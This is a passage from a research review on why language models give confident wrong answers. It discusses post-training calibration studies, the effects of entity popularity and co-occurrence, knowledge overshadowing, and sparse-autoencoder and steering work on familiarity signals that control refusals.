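This comparison covers the full range of web presence, including the middle, but Münch and colleagues did not test factual knowledge of the species, so it shows how confidence changes with familiarity but not how accuracy does. A correlation also reflects only the order of the ratings. If a model rated its knowledge as extensive for common species and moderate for obscure ones, its ratings could correlate strongly with web presence even if it could answer almost no questions about the obscure species correctly.

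In a separate test, 57 models rated their knowledge of 200 invented names, such as "Luminaricella splendens". The most cautious models claimed moderate or extensive knowledge in at most 0.5% of responses, and the least cautious in about 65%. Münch and colleagues report these results separately from the same models' ratings of moderately known species. Comparing the two would show whether self-rated knowledge drops sharply for invented names.

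### How post-training affects near-certain errors

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Alignment Paradox* that post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give preferred responses, greatly increases the number of errors the model makes with near-certainty. They compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 12,509 questions from PopQA and 9,758 from TriviaQA, a set written by trivia enthusiasts.

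They defined confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's tokens and counted errors with a confidence of 0.95 or above. If the two tokens of "Scranton" have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.98, the confidence is 0.70. Longer answers can meet the threshold with a lower overall probability, about 0.81 for a four-token answer.

| Model | Near-certain errors before post-training | Near-certain errors after | Share of near-certain answers that were wrong, before | Share wrong, after |
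|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

The last two columns follow from the numbers of correct and wrong answers above the threshold. They matter because post-training also increased the number of correct near-certain answers, so near-certain errors would probably have risen even if calibration had stayed the same. But a much larger share of the near-certain answers were wrong, so calibration clearly worsened. Two annotators checked 500 of these errors and confirmed 493 as false statements, such as the claim that Guillermo del Toro directed *Star Wars*.

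The exact size of the increase in near-certain errors is uncertain, although both versions of the results in the paper show a large one. In another breakdown in the same paper, Qwen3-8B makes 92 near-certain errors before post-training and 924 afterwards, a tenfold increase instead of a 35-fold one. Accuracy also rises with post-training in that breakdown but falls in the main results.

Chat formatting explains only part of the increase. When Huang and colleagues removed it from the prompts, the three post-trained models they tested still made 4 to 14 times as many near-certain errors as their base models.

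They also followed one Llama-3.1-8B model through the published stages of its training. The base model made 63 near-certain errors, which were 4% of its near-certain answers. Errors of this kind rose to 258 (8%) after training on example responses, 621 (12%) after training on preferences between responses, and 852 (13%) after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

Asking the same question again exposed few of these errors. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers with moderate randomness, Mistral repeated the same wrong entity about 68% of the time and Qwen3-8B about 72%, so agreement across samples would often have been high as well.

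Huang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to a common method of preference training, direct preference optimisation. Let Δ measure how much more strongly the model favours the preferred response over the rejected one than it did before this training. The loss and its slope are

$$L = -\ln \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which lies between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant. The slope is always negative, so widening the difference between the two responses always lowers the loss, even if the model has no knowledge of the entity.

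This argument shows that nothing in the loss stops confidence from growing, but the slope that drives the growth shrinks quickly. When βΔ is 5, it is only about 1% of its value at zero. The argument also covers only responses in the training data, so it doesn't prove that a model will become confident about other entities.

An experiment with Mistral-7B suggests that the effect matters mainly after prolonged training. Capping the difference reduced near-certain errors by 2% after one pass through the preference data and by 35% after eight passes.

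### Near-certain errors on TriviaQA and PopQA

The second breakdown separates the two question sets to roughly compare how far accuracy and confidence fall. Each cell gives the TriviaQA figure, then the PopQA figure, for post-trained models.

| Model | Accuracy | Answers at 0.95 confidence or above | Near-certain errors per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60% / 38% | 50% / 46% | 4.6% / 9.4% |
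| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% / 43% | 54% / 46% | 1.7% / 4.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61% / 44% | 55% / 48% | 2.5% / 5.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67% / 49% | 63% / 55% | 3.3% / 6.5% |

Huang and colleagues treat TriviaQA as a set of common facts and PopQA as a set of obscure ones. Accuracy was 17 to 21 points lower on PopQA than on TriviaQA, but the share of near-certain answers was only 5 to 9 points lower, so near-certain errors were about twice as common. Like the comparison between SciQ and PopQA, this one is between whole question sets, which differ in how their questions were written as well as in how obscure the facts are.

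The near-certain errors also differed between the two datasets. Huang and colleagues checked how highly each model ranked the first token of the correct answer among all possible tokens. In Mistral-7B, the median rank was 6 on TriviaQA and 42 on PopQA. In Qwen3-8B, it was 5 on TriviaQA and 16 on PopQA. The correct token was among Mistral's top five for 46% of these errors on TriviaQA and 21% on PopQA.

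On TriviaQA, the correct answer was often a close competitor to the model's wrong answer, which suggests that the model had stored something about the correct answer but failed to retrieve it. On PopQA, the model more often seemed not to have stored the fact. Confidence can be near-total in both cases, so high confidence in a wrong answer doesn't show that the model had stored anything about the right one.

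### A possible peak at middling popularity

Of the studies that check whether answers are correct, only the one by Huang and colleagues reports confident errors at several levels of popularity, including a middle one. They state that near-certain errors on PopQA peaked among subjects with 10 to 10,000 monthly page views. If so, these errors were less common for both the most popular subjects and those with fewer than 10 views, which would fit the stronger version of the claim, that confident errors become less frequent again among the rarest entities.

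It would also mean that the models' probabilities eventually fell for the most obscure subjects, unlike the stated confidence in Ravikumar's audit. The two results are compatible because the studies measured confidence differently and used different tasks.

But subjects at the top of the band have a thousand times as many page views as those at the bottom, and the band includes many subjects that other studies would place in the tail. The peak could therefore lie among quite obscure entities. PopQA also probably has few subjects with under 10 views a month, which would make the error rate below the band imprecise. Huang and colleagues describe the band as part of the "long tail", so they don't present it as evidence about moderately familiar entities in particular.

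PopQA contains no invented entities, so this result can't show whether near-certain errors are less common for unseen entities than for those in the band. The page views measure only the popularity of each question's subject, but a model's confidence may also depend on the popularity of the wrong answer.

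## Does the confidence come from a familiar wrong answer?

If a model confidently says that Stan Coveleski was born in Cleveland, the city he pitched for, his name may be familiar to it, which would fit the claim. But Cleveland is a well-known city, and many texts mention it with Coveleski. The model's confidence could depend more on how familiar the answer is, or how familiar the two are as a pair, than on how familiar the subject is. If so, sorting questions by how popular their subjects are would miss much of what makes errors confident.

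### Are wrong answers more popular than the right ones?

Ni and colleagues examined this with questions built from Wikidata about who directed each of 10,964 films, who performed each of 2,157 songs, and in which city each of 13,309 basketball players was born. They measured the popularity of subjects and answers by sitelinks, the familiarity of each pairing by the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both, and confidence by average token probability. They tested six models: ChatGPT (a 2023 version of GPT-3.5) and five open models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters.

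Between about 40% and 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers were more popular than the correct ones, depending on the question set. For the other five models, the range was 44% to 79%. These figures are less striking given that about half of the wrong answers would be more popular if a model drew them at random from the same pool as the correct ones. For films and songs, the open models' figures were between 44% and 64%. The wrong directors ChatGPT named were typically less popular than the correct ones, with a median of 5 sitelinks against 21.

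The preference for popular answers is much clearer for basketball players' birthplaces, where 69% to 79% of the open models' wrong answers were more popular than the correct ones. ChatGPT's wrong cities had a median of 186 sitelinks, compared with 75 for the correct ones. It also named the same cities repeatedly. The number of different cities was 13% of the number of wrong answers, compared with 79% for film directors.

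Even this pattern could result from sensible guessing. More players come from big cities than from small towns, so a model that knows nothing about a player is most likely to be right if it names a big city. Most of its errors will then be about players from smaller places, and its wrong answers will nearly always be more popular than the correct ones. Such guesses are a problem only when the model gives them with high confidence.

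### Separating the subject from the pairing

To find out what confidence in a wrong answer depends on, Ni and colleagues used partial correlation, which measures how closely two things are related after allowing for others. They replaced each measure with its rank, removed the part that the other measures could predict, and correlated what remained. With a single control variable, z, the result is

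$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose confidence has a correlation of 0.3 with the subject's popularity and 0.6 with the number of articles that mention both subject and answer, and that popularity and the number of shared articles have a correlation of 0.5. The partial correlation between confidence and popularity, controlling for shared articles, is then zero, because 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0. The partial correlation between confidence and shared articles, controlling for popularity, is still 0.54.

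Ni and colleagues controlled for two measures at a time. The table shows their results for wrong answers only, from the three models they analysed on all three question sets.

| Questions | Model | Shared articles | Subject popularity | Answer popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film directors | ChatGPT | 0.499 | 0.060 | −0.112 |
| Film directors | Llama-3-8B | 0.267 | 0.045 | 0.186 |
| Film directors | Qwen2-7B | 0.179 | 0.046 | 0.263 |
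| Song performers | ChatGPT | 0.656 | 0.011 | −0.014 |
| Song performers | Llama-3-8B | 0.458 | 0.105 | 0.012 |
| Song performers | Qwen2-7B | 0.140 | 0.084 | 0.105 |
| Players' birthplaces | ChatGPT | 0.040 | 0.161 | −0.100 |
| Players' birthplaces | Llama-3-8B | −0.102 | 0.158 | −0.016 |
| Players' birthplaces | Qwen2-7B | −0.024 | 0.168 | 0.099 |

When ChatGPT named the wrong performer for a song, its confidence was strongly related to how many articles mentioned both the song and that performer, and hardly at all to the song's own popularity. In all six models, confidence in wrong answers about films and songs was more strongly related to the number of shared articles than to the popularity of the film or song. The popularity of the answer was also related to confidence in some cases, and for films this was the strongest of the three relationships in all four Qwen models.

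Subject popularity can affect confidence even when its partial correlation is low. In the numerical example, confidence rises with the subject's popularity, but the partial correlation doesn't show this because popular subjects also share more articles with the answers. If a song has many shared articles because it is well known, controlling for those articles removes part of the effect that the claim is about. Ni and colleagues report only the partial correlations, so the size of the overall effect is unknown.

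The two measures also differ in quality. The songs that ChatGPT got wrong had a median of only 7 sitelinks, so sitelink counts can rank them only coarsely. Article counts measure the pairing more directly, and a noisier measure will usually have a lower correlation. Some of the answers counted as wrong may also be correct, because several artists can record the same song and Wikidata may list a different one from the one ChatGPT named. Such an answer would probably share many articles with the song, and the model would be right to be confident in it.

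### Basketball players' birthplaces

The pattern reverses for basketball players. All three models tended to be more confident in the wrong city when the player was better known. In each model, popularity had the strongest correlation with confidence in wrong answers, at about 0.16, while shared articles had almost none. The correlation with popularity is weak, but with more than 8,000 wrong answers per model, it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

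Ni and colleagues attribute the difference to how rarely articles mention a player together with a city. The median wrong city ChatGPT gave appeared in one article with the player, so the counts varied too little to reveal much correlation. That explains why shared articles stopped mattering, but not why the player's own popularity began to matter.

If a familiar name raises confidence when the fact is missing, the effect should be easiest to see in questions about athletes' birthplaces. Texts about an athlete often leave this fact out, and the models knew few of the players' birthplaces. ChatGPT answered correctly for 35% of the players, Llama-3-8B for 13% and Qwen2-7B for 10%. The evidence would be more convincing if the effect were larger and also appeared in other sets of poorly documented facts.

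### What the counts add to calibration

Ni and colleagues also used their popularity measures to correct the models' confidence. They trained a small neural network that used an answer's original confidence and the popularity measures to predict whether the answer was right. On answers the network had not seen in training, ECE fell from 0.356 to 0.050, and mean confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254.

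Nearly all the improvement in ECE came from rescaling the confidence. A network of the same design that used only confidence reduced ECE to 0.052. The popularity measures mainly helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding the number of shared articles raised AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877 and the share of answers correctly classified as right or wrong from 77.1% to 82.6%. Adding the subject's popularity instead raised that share to only 77.9%.

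Shared articles help separate correct answers from wrong ones given with similar confidence, because correct answers tend to have more of them. In the five open models, among the most confident quarter of answers about films, correct directors shared an average of 16 more articles with the film than wrong directors did. A familiar pairing is therefore usually a sign that an answer is right. Familiarity may explain why some errors are more confident than others, but withholding answers with familiar pairings would remove more correct answers than errors.

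### Popular options in multiple-choice questions

The multiple-choice study by Abdallah and colleagues appears to show a much larger effect. They report that confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 however popular the chosen option was, while accuracy fell from 0.45 for the least popular choices to 0.03 for the most popular. Much of this fall comes from how they built the questions.

GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers to each of 12,210 questions, ranging from well-known names to obscure ones. Abdallah and colleagues scored these answers by Wikipedia page views and combined them with the correct answer in six ways to make four-option questions. The version they call the popular trap used the three most popular wrong answers, all more popular than the correct one. They then scaled popularity within each question so that the most popular option scored 1.

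The correct option in the popular trap is always the least popular of the four, so a model that chooses the most popular option is always wrong. To see the effect of this design, suppose a model ignores popularity and answers 1,000 questions, always with the same confidence. It chooses the correct option 400 times and each wrong option 200 times. The correct option always has a popularity score of 0.1, and the wrong ones have scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.

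| Popularity of chosen option | Choices | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (up to 0.3) | 600 | 400 | 67% |
| Medium (above 0.3, up to 0.7) | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| High (above 0.7) | 200 | 0 | 0% |

This model has no bias toward popular names, yet its accuracy falls sharply as the names it chooses become more popular, while its confidence stays level. The rank correlation between choosing correctly and the popularity of the choice is −0.89, the same figure that Abdallah and colleagues report for one of their models as evidence of bias. If the correct option were always the most popular one, the same model would appear most accurate when it chose popular names.

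The reported fall in accuracy isn't steady for one of the study's four sources of questions. The appendix gives an accuracy of 0.46 for low-popularity choices, 0.57 for medium ones and 0.04 for high ones.

Comparing overall accuracy between versions avoids this problem because the question and the correct answer stay the same. Across the 22 open models, average accuracy was 42.5% with randomly chosen wrong options, 43.8% in the popular trap and 43.3% in a version designed to make the correct option the most popular. Popular wrong options therefore didn't cause more errors on average. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some famous names have little to do with the question and are easy to rule out, which could hide a tendency to choose popular names.

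Stronger models were somewhat more susceptible. On 874 multi-step reasoning questions, accuracy fell from 65.1% with random options to 58.7% in the popular trap for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 62.8% to 55.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 70.1% to 64.5% for o1-mini. This is better evidence that familiar wrong answers attract some errors, but the study doesn't report how confident these models were.

With random options, on the largest source of questions, the correlation between confidence and the popularity of the chosen option was between −0.12 and 0.05 in every open model. The models were about as confident when they chose a popular name as when they chose an obscure one. These correlations include correct choices as well as wrong ones, and the models could see all four names, so a familiar name had no advantage in coming to mind. Still, the correlations count against the idea that a popular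 answer is enough to make a model confident.

### When the wrong scientist is the more famous one

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer more direct evidence against a simple preference for famous names. They searched the profiles of 9,090 scientists with Wikipedia pages for pairs with similar careers. For each pair, Gemini wrote a short biography that fitted both scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. In one question, models must decide whether a theoretical physicist with several honours who never won the Nobel Prize in Physics is Edward Witten or Albert Einstein.

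GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 each answered 2,925 such questions at two levels of reasoning. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Most of the errors disappeared when the prompt included both scientists' profiles, which means the models could compare the scientists once they had the facts.

The models often had the relevant facts even when they chose the wrong scientist. Hu and colleagues asked separately whether each of the two scientists fitted the deciding fact, such as whether Einstein had won the prize. At its high reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 answered both questions correctly in 53% of the cases where it had chosen the wrong scientist. The models' average stated confidence in their wrong choices was still fairly high, between 62% and 93%, although for most models it was lower than for correct choices.

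Hu and colleagues found that models chose the wrong scientist less often when that scientist was the more famous of the two, which is the opposite of what we would expect if fame attracted these errors. They measured fame by combining page views, page length and external links, and the result held in all eight settings. GPT-5.2 at high reasoning chose wrongly in 8.20% of cases when the wrong scientist was more famous, and in 13.52% when the wrong scientist was not. For Claude at low reasoning, the figures were 17.40% and 34.19%.

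A famous wrong option may be easier to reject because the model has learned more about it. A model that has reliably learned that Einstein won the Nobel Prize can rule him out when the correct answer is someone who didn't. Models made more errors when they lacked the fact that excluded the wrong scientist than when they lacked the fact about the right one. GPT-5.2 at high reasoning had error rates of 46% and 32%, respectively. Fame could therefore both attract errors and help prevent them, with the second effect larger.

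Hu and colleagues also looked at cases where the model had given the same answer about both scientists, so its knowledge did not favour either. The models chose the more famous scientist in 45% to 50% of these cases, depending on the setting, which shows no sign of a preference for fame.

Hu and colleagues propose that associations specific to a relation, such as a scientist's link with a particular award or university, can override the fact that decides the answer. This resembles the result for shared articles in Ni and colleagues' song questions. But Hu and colleagues did not measure how often these associations appeared in the training text, so their explanation remains an interpretation. Their questions also offered two names to choose from, whereas an open question about Coveleski's birthplace offers none. A model might be more likely to give a famous answer to an open question, even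 if fame gives that answer no advantage in a choice between two.

### Knowledge overshadowing

Related work suggests that one familiar piece of knowledge can suppress another. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) studies prompts that contain a common condition and a rarer one. For example, a model asked who sang the Polish version of a famous American song might name the American singer. The paper tests for this by deleting the rarer condition, here the word "Polish", and checking whether the probabilities of the model's answer change. If they barely change, the common condition has overshadowed the rare one.

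*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) reports that the rate of such errors rises log-linearly with the popularity of one piece of knowledge relative to the other, so each tenfold increase in relative popularity adds about the same amount to the error rate. The popularity figures are approximate for models trained on real text, because such text can express a fact in too many ways to count exactly.

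This work focuses on how familiar an answer is relative to its competitor, rather than on its own. If 60 texts link Coveleski to Cleveland and two link him to Shamokin, the ratio is 30 to 1. But the law concerns how often the model gives the wrong answer, and doesn't establish how confident the model is when it does.

### Predictions for moderately familiar subjects

Where confident errors peak should depend on whether the confidence comes from a familiar answer or from a familiar pairing of entity and answer. If a popular answer were enough to make a model confident, the model could name Chicago as an invented athlete's birthplace as confidently as a real athlete's. Confident errors would then be at least as common for unseen athletes as for moderately familiar ones.

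If confidence depends on how often an entity and an answer appear together, confident errors could well peak at moderately familiar entities. No text mentions an invented athlete alongside any city. Suppose that 30% of the texts about each real athlete mention his team's city and 1% mention his birthplace. An athlete with 200 texts then has 60 that mention the team's city and two that mention his birthplace. The model may have learned only the first link, and so confidently give the team's city as his birthplace. For an athlete with 20,000 texts, 200 mention the birthplace, and the model has a much better chance of learning it.

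The ratio between the two links is 30 to 1 in both cases, so relative popularity alone would not make errors less common for the famous athlete. The peak also requires that a model can learn a fact that is stated often enough, even when a competing link is more common.

A peak in confident errors about moderately familiar entities would therefore fit both subject familiarity and familiar pairings. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing athletes whose names are equally familiar, some of whom spent their careers in one city while others moved between ten. Models should make more confident errors about the one-city athletes if the pairing matters, but the groups should not differ if only the familiarity of the name matters.

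Ni and colleagues grouped questions by the number of articles that mention both the subject and the correct answer, then split each group by the ratio of that number to the subject's popularity. Accuracy was higher where the ratio was higher, which suggests that a fact is harder to recall when it is a small part of what people write about a subject. But their partial correlations for films show the opposite, with accuracy higher for more popular films after controlling for the number of shared articles. The groups may have been so broad that questions with a higher ratio also had more shared articles, which could explain their higher accuracy.

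None of these studies reports confident errors for separate bands of subject popularity, so they leave the prediction about moderately familiar subjects untested. If confidence in wrong answers rose up to moderately popular songs and then fell again, its overall correlation with popularity could still be close to zero, like the 0.011 for ChatGPT. Ni and colleagues could check this by sorting their answers into popularity bands, since they already have the counts and confidence scores. To include the lowest level of familiarity, they would also need to ask about invented songs and players and keep the cases where a model gave no answer, which they left out of the calibration data.

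## Why would recognising a name lead a model to answer without the facts?

One proposed mechanism is that whether a model answers or declines depends mainly on how familiar the name is, while recalling the fact is a separate process that may fail. A familiar pairing may explain which wrong answer the model gives, but not why it answers instead of declining.

Developers train many models to decline questions they can't answer, and declining becomes the default response. As a model processes a question, its early and middle layers combine the parts of the name and produce a signal of how familiar the name is. A strong signal suppresses the default. Other parts of the model retrieve the requested fact and carry it to the end of the question, where the answer begins. If retrieval fails, nothing restores the default, and the model writes a plausible guess.

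Tadeo Varnquist's name produces a weak signal, so the model declines to give his birthplace. Pelé's name produces a strong one, and the model retrieves Três Corações. Stan Coveleski's name might be familiar enough to suppress the model's default of declining, even though the model never learned that he was born in Shamokin. If recognition controls how often the model answers and retrieval controls how often it is correct, attempts could rise before accuracy does as names become more familiar, producing a peak in confident errors at moderate familiarity.

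Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced "known answer" circuits inside a model and found that their failures produce hallucinations, according to the summary in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn’t Know?* Other researchers have looked for similar parts in small open models, where they can read and change the internal states.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

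At each layer, a model represents every token as a vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands long. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from this vector, such as whether a name is real or invented. If the probe works on names it wasn't trained on, the vector contains that information, but the model may not use it.

A single number in the vector seldom has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a much larger dictionary:

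$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\,d_j$$

Here x is the model's vector, b is a constant, each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each a is how strongly that direction is active. Training rewards the autoencoder for reconstructing x accurately with few active directions. Researchers can often interpret these directions, called features. One might be active mainly on film names, for example.

Steering tests whether a direction affects what the model does. Researchers add a multiple of it to the vector while the model is running:

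$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

If a positive α makes the model answer more often and a negative α makes it decline, the direction can influence whether the model answers. This is causal evidence, which a probe can't provide. But a large α can push the model into a state that no real question would produce, so steering doesn't show that the direction normally has this effect.

### Features for known and unknown names

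Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to search Google's Gemma 2 models for features that respond to familiarity. They had the models complete facts from Wikidata about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded entities with exactly one right.

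For each feature, they took the share of known names on which it was active and subtracted the share of unknown names on which it was active. A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. They then looked for features that scored well on all four entity types and found the best ones in the middle layers.

The best known-entity feature was active on *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", while the best unknown-entity feature was active on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The features also behaved as expected on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. These titles are closer to real unseen entities than invented names are, although some may have matched text in the training data.

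The definition of "known" makes the results harder to compare with the claim. If a model recognised a player but got every fact about him wrong, he would count as unknown. A feature that tracked only the familiarity of names would be active on such players, so it would separate known from unknown players less well. The clean separation suggests either that there were few such players or that the features partly track whether the model can recall facts. Moderately familiar entities, about which a model might know a single fact, would often have been discarded.

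### Turning refusals on and off

To test whether these features affect refusals, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model 100 questions about unknown entities. When they strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the model refused almost every question, and it also refused to answer one about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example the model made up an answer to a question about the non-existent player Wilson Brown that it had previously declined.

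They also altered the model's weights so that no layer could write to the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply. Refusals in this model therefore seem to depend more on an active signal that a name is unfamiliar than on a default that a familiar name suppresses. The two explanations are compatible if a familiar name turns off the unfamiliarity signal. Under either explanation, recognising a name would make the model more likely to answer.

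The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which Google had not yet trained to refuse such questions. Their effect on the chat model suggests that the later training used an existing recognition signal. The effects were smaller in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The steering was also strong, as Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as long as the one it modified.

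The signal had less influence on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, the model tended to answer "yes" even for unknown entities, and steering changed this only slightly.

Brzezinka controlled refusals similarly well in Gemma-4-12B with a weaker intervention. He averaged the model's internal vectors for 42 famous Polish athletes, subtracted the average for 84 obscure or invented ones, and used the difference as a familiarity direction. Pushing the model's vectors away from familiarity raised the refusal rate for the famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing them towards familiarity lowered the rate for the other athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies instead. A push of about 13% of the vector's length was enough to remove all these refusals, although he applied it at every position in the text rather than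 only around the name.

Random directions of equal length never produced a refusal. At the strengths where the familiarity direction made the model refuse every famous athlete, random directions produced garbled text. They are a rather crude control, so they can't show that familiarity is the only meaningful direction that affects refusal.

Brzezinka also found a direction in a later layer that distinguished refused from answered questions about obscure and invented athletes. Pushing the model's activations against this direction reduced refusals about these athletes from 73% to 36% but had no effect on refusals about famous athletes. This supports the idea that detecting familiarity and choosing to decline are separate stages.

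Without steering, the few famous athletes that the model refused to describe tended to have lower familiarity scores than those it described (AUROC 0.955). Among obscure and invented athletes, the scores hardly predicted refusals (AUROC about 0.6). As Brzezinka acknowledges, the experiments show that the direction can control refusals, but not that the model's own familiarity signal normally does.

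A more direct test of the claim would take moderately familiar names about which a model gives confident wrong answers, and weaken the recognition signal. If recognition causes those answers, the model should then refuse instead. Neither study tried this. Ferrando and colleagues left out entities between known and unknown, and Brzezinka compared famous athletes with obscure and invented ones.

### A default that depends on the question

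Familiarity can't explain all of Gemma-4-12B's refusals. When Brzezinka tested it on 320 entities, a quarter of them invented, it refused 58% of questions about athletes, 64% about writers and 52% about musicians, but only 3% about cities. Even if every refusal about a city concerned an invented one, the model would still have answered about 88% of the questions about invented cities.

Brzezinka interprets this as caution about biographies rather than a pure test of knowledge. The same model could therefore make the most confident errors about moderately familiar entities when they are people but not when they are cities. It would have to get at least 88% of questions about moderately familiar cities wrong to make more confident errors about them than about invented ones.

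Recognising a name cannot suppress a model's default of declining to answer if the model has no such default. PLLuM-12B, a model adapted to Polish by further training on Polish text, had internal signals that separated real names from invented ones, but Brzezinka found no refusals in 1,600 of its answers.

### Recognition without recall

The first Polish study, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, shows how much better a model can be at recognising a name than at recalling facts about it. Brzezinka measured activity at the last token of the question, before the model began its answer. He used two measures of how concentrated a layer's activity was in a few neurons. These measures need no training, but the layer must still be chosen.

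They separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in all four domains and all four model sizes. A trained probe scored 0.99 to 1.00. Choosing the best of many layers can make random data look informative, so Brzezinka repeated the choice with shuffled labels. Only 5% of the shuffled runs scored above about 0.70 to 0.74, far below the real results.

The separation was about as clean between famous and obscure real names, at 0.96 to 1.00, so it didn't depend on oddities in the invented names. It didn't depend much on the language of the question either. In his second study, Brzezinka trained probes on Polish questions and tested them on English ones about the same entities, and vice versa. The probes kept 96% to 101% of their original AUROC.

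The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, separated famous from invented names almost perfectly, but it described none of the famous athletes fully correctly. Recognising a famous name therefore seems much easier for a model than recalling facts about the person.

Correctness was much harder to predict from the same activity. Among famous athletes, the concentration measures predicted it no better than a simple measure of uncertainty about the first token. The trained probe reached 0.93 in the largest model, but Brzezinka calls this result suggestive rather than established. In one other case, the probe scored below the level that shuffled labels could reach by chance.

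Comparing five sampled answers separated famous from invented names less well than familiarity did, at 0.71 to 0.83, but better predicted correctness among famous athletes, with an AUROC of up to 0.87. Agreement between answers therefore carries information about recall that familiarity lacks.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predicted which of a model's answers were wrong. The best one in an earlier Gemma model had an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature was active on passages about undisclosed or unknown information, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation. The model thus answered despite some internal sign that its answer might be wrong.

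### Graded and nearly all-or-nothing recognition

Where confident errors peak also depends on how recognition rises with exposure. Brzezinka measured this rise using real entities in ten popularity bands. He trained a probe to distinguish the most popular 30% from invented names, then correlated the probe's score with page views across all the real entities. The table gives the average correlation over the four domains.

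| Model | Parameters | Correlation with page views |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik | 1.5 billion | 0.35 |
| Bielik | 11 billion | 0.57 |
| PLLuM | 8 billion | 0.36 |
| PLLuM | 12 billion | 0.28 |
| Gemma-4 | 12 billion | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 0.11 |

In the largest Bielik model, both the score and the accuracy of answers rose across the whole popularity range. In the largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models, the score separated real names from invented ones but changed little between obscure and popular names.

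Further training on Polish text seems to have caused much of the difference. Developers built the smaller PLLuM model from a Llama model with a correlation of 0.19, and the larger one from a Mistral model with a correlation of 0.10. Both correlations rose by about 0.17 after the Polish training, which left the models' architecture and size unchanged.

Whether recognition is all-or-nothing or graded affects how often a model answers without the facts. Suppose a model answers 10% of questions about invented names, and its answers are right 10% of the time for rare entities, 40% for moderately familiar ones and 90% for famous ones. If recognition is all-or-nothing, the model might answer 90% of questions about any real entity. If recognition is graded, it might answer 40% of questions about rare entities, 80% about moderately familiar ones and 90% about famous ones.

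| Entities | Confident errors, all-or-nothing recognition | Confident errors, graded recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | 10% | 10% |
| Rare | 81% | 36% |
| Moderately familiar | 54% | 48% |
| Famous | 9% | 9% |

In both cases, the model makes more confident errors about moderately familiar entities than about invented ones. But if recognition is all-or-nothing, these errors are most common for the rarest entities the model recognises. The stronger claim, that these errors are also less common among the rarest real entities than among moderately familiar ones, holds only if recognition is graded or begins only at a moderate level of exposure.

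Gemma-4 and Qwen3 may recognise names by degrees, even though their scores were nearly flat. A probe trained to tell popular names from invented ones could give nearly every real name a high score, even if the model's own signal varied. The names were also all Polish, and even the more popular ones may be only slightly familiar to models trained on less Polish text. Scores might rise more clearly across a set of internationally known names.

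The scores also don't measure how often a model attempts an answer. Bielik had the most graded recognition but almost never refused. Gemma-4-12B was the only model that refused on its own, although its score was nearly flat.

### Wrong answers that draw on knowledge of the subject

After recognising a name, a model may retrieve related information instead of the requested fact. Ferrando and colleagues traced how Gemma retrieves facts. Early parts of the model gather the pieces of a name at its last token. Later attention heads, which move information between positions, then carry facts about the entity to the end of the prompt. These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones.

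Strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even for known names, while strengthening the known-entity feature increased it. Recognition and retrieval are therefore not fully separate. A familiar name may make a model both more likely to answer and more likely to draw on whatever it has learned about the entity, such as the city an athlete played for when the question is about his birthplace.

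Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied errors of this kind in *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*, an earlier version of *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*. They had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 sentences about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. They called an error associated if the answer relied on the model's internal representation of the person, and unassociated if it didn't. In their example of Barack Obama's birthplace, "Chicago" would be an associated error, because Obama has strong links with the city, and "Tokyo" would be an unassociated one.

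| Llama-3-8B's responses | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 29% |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 11% |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 60% |

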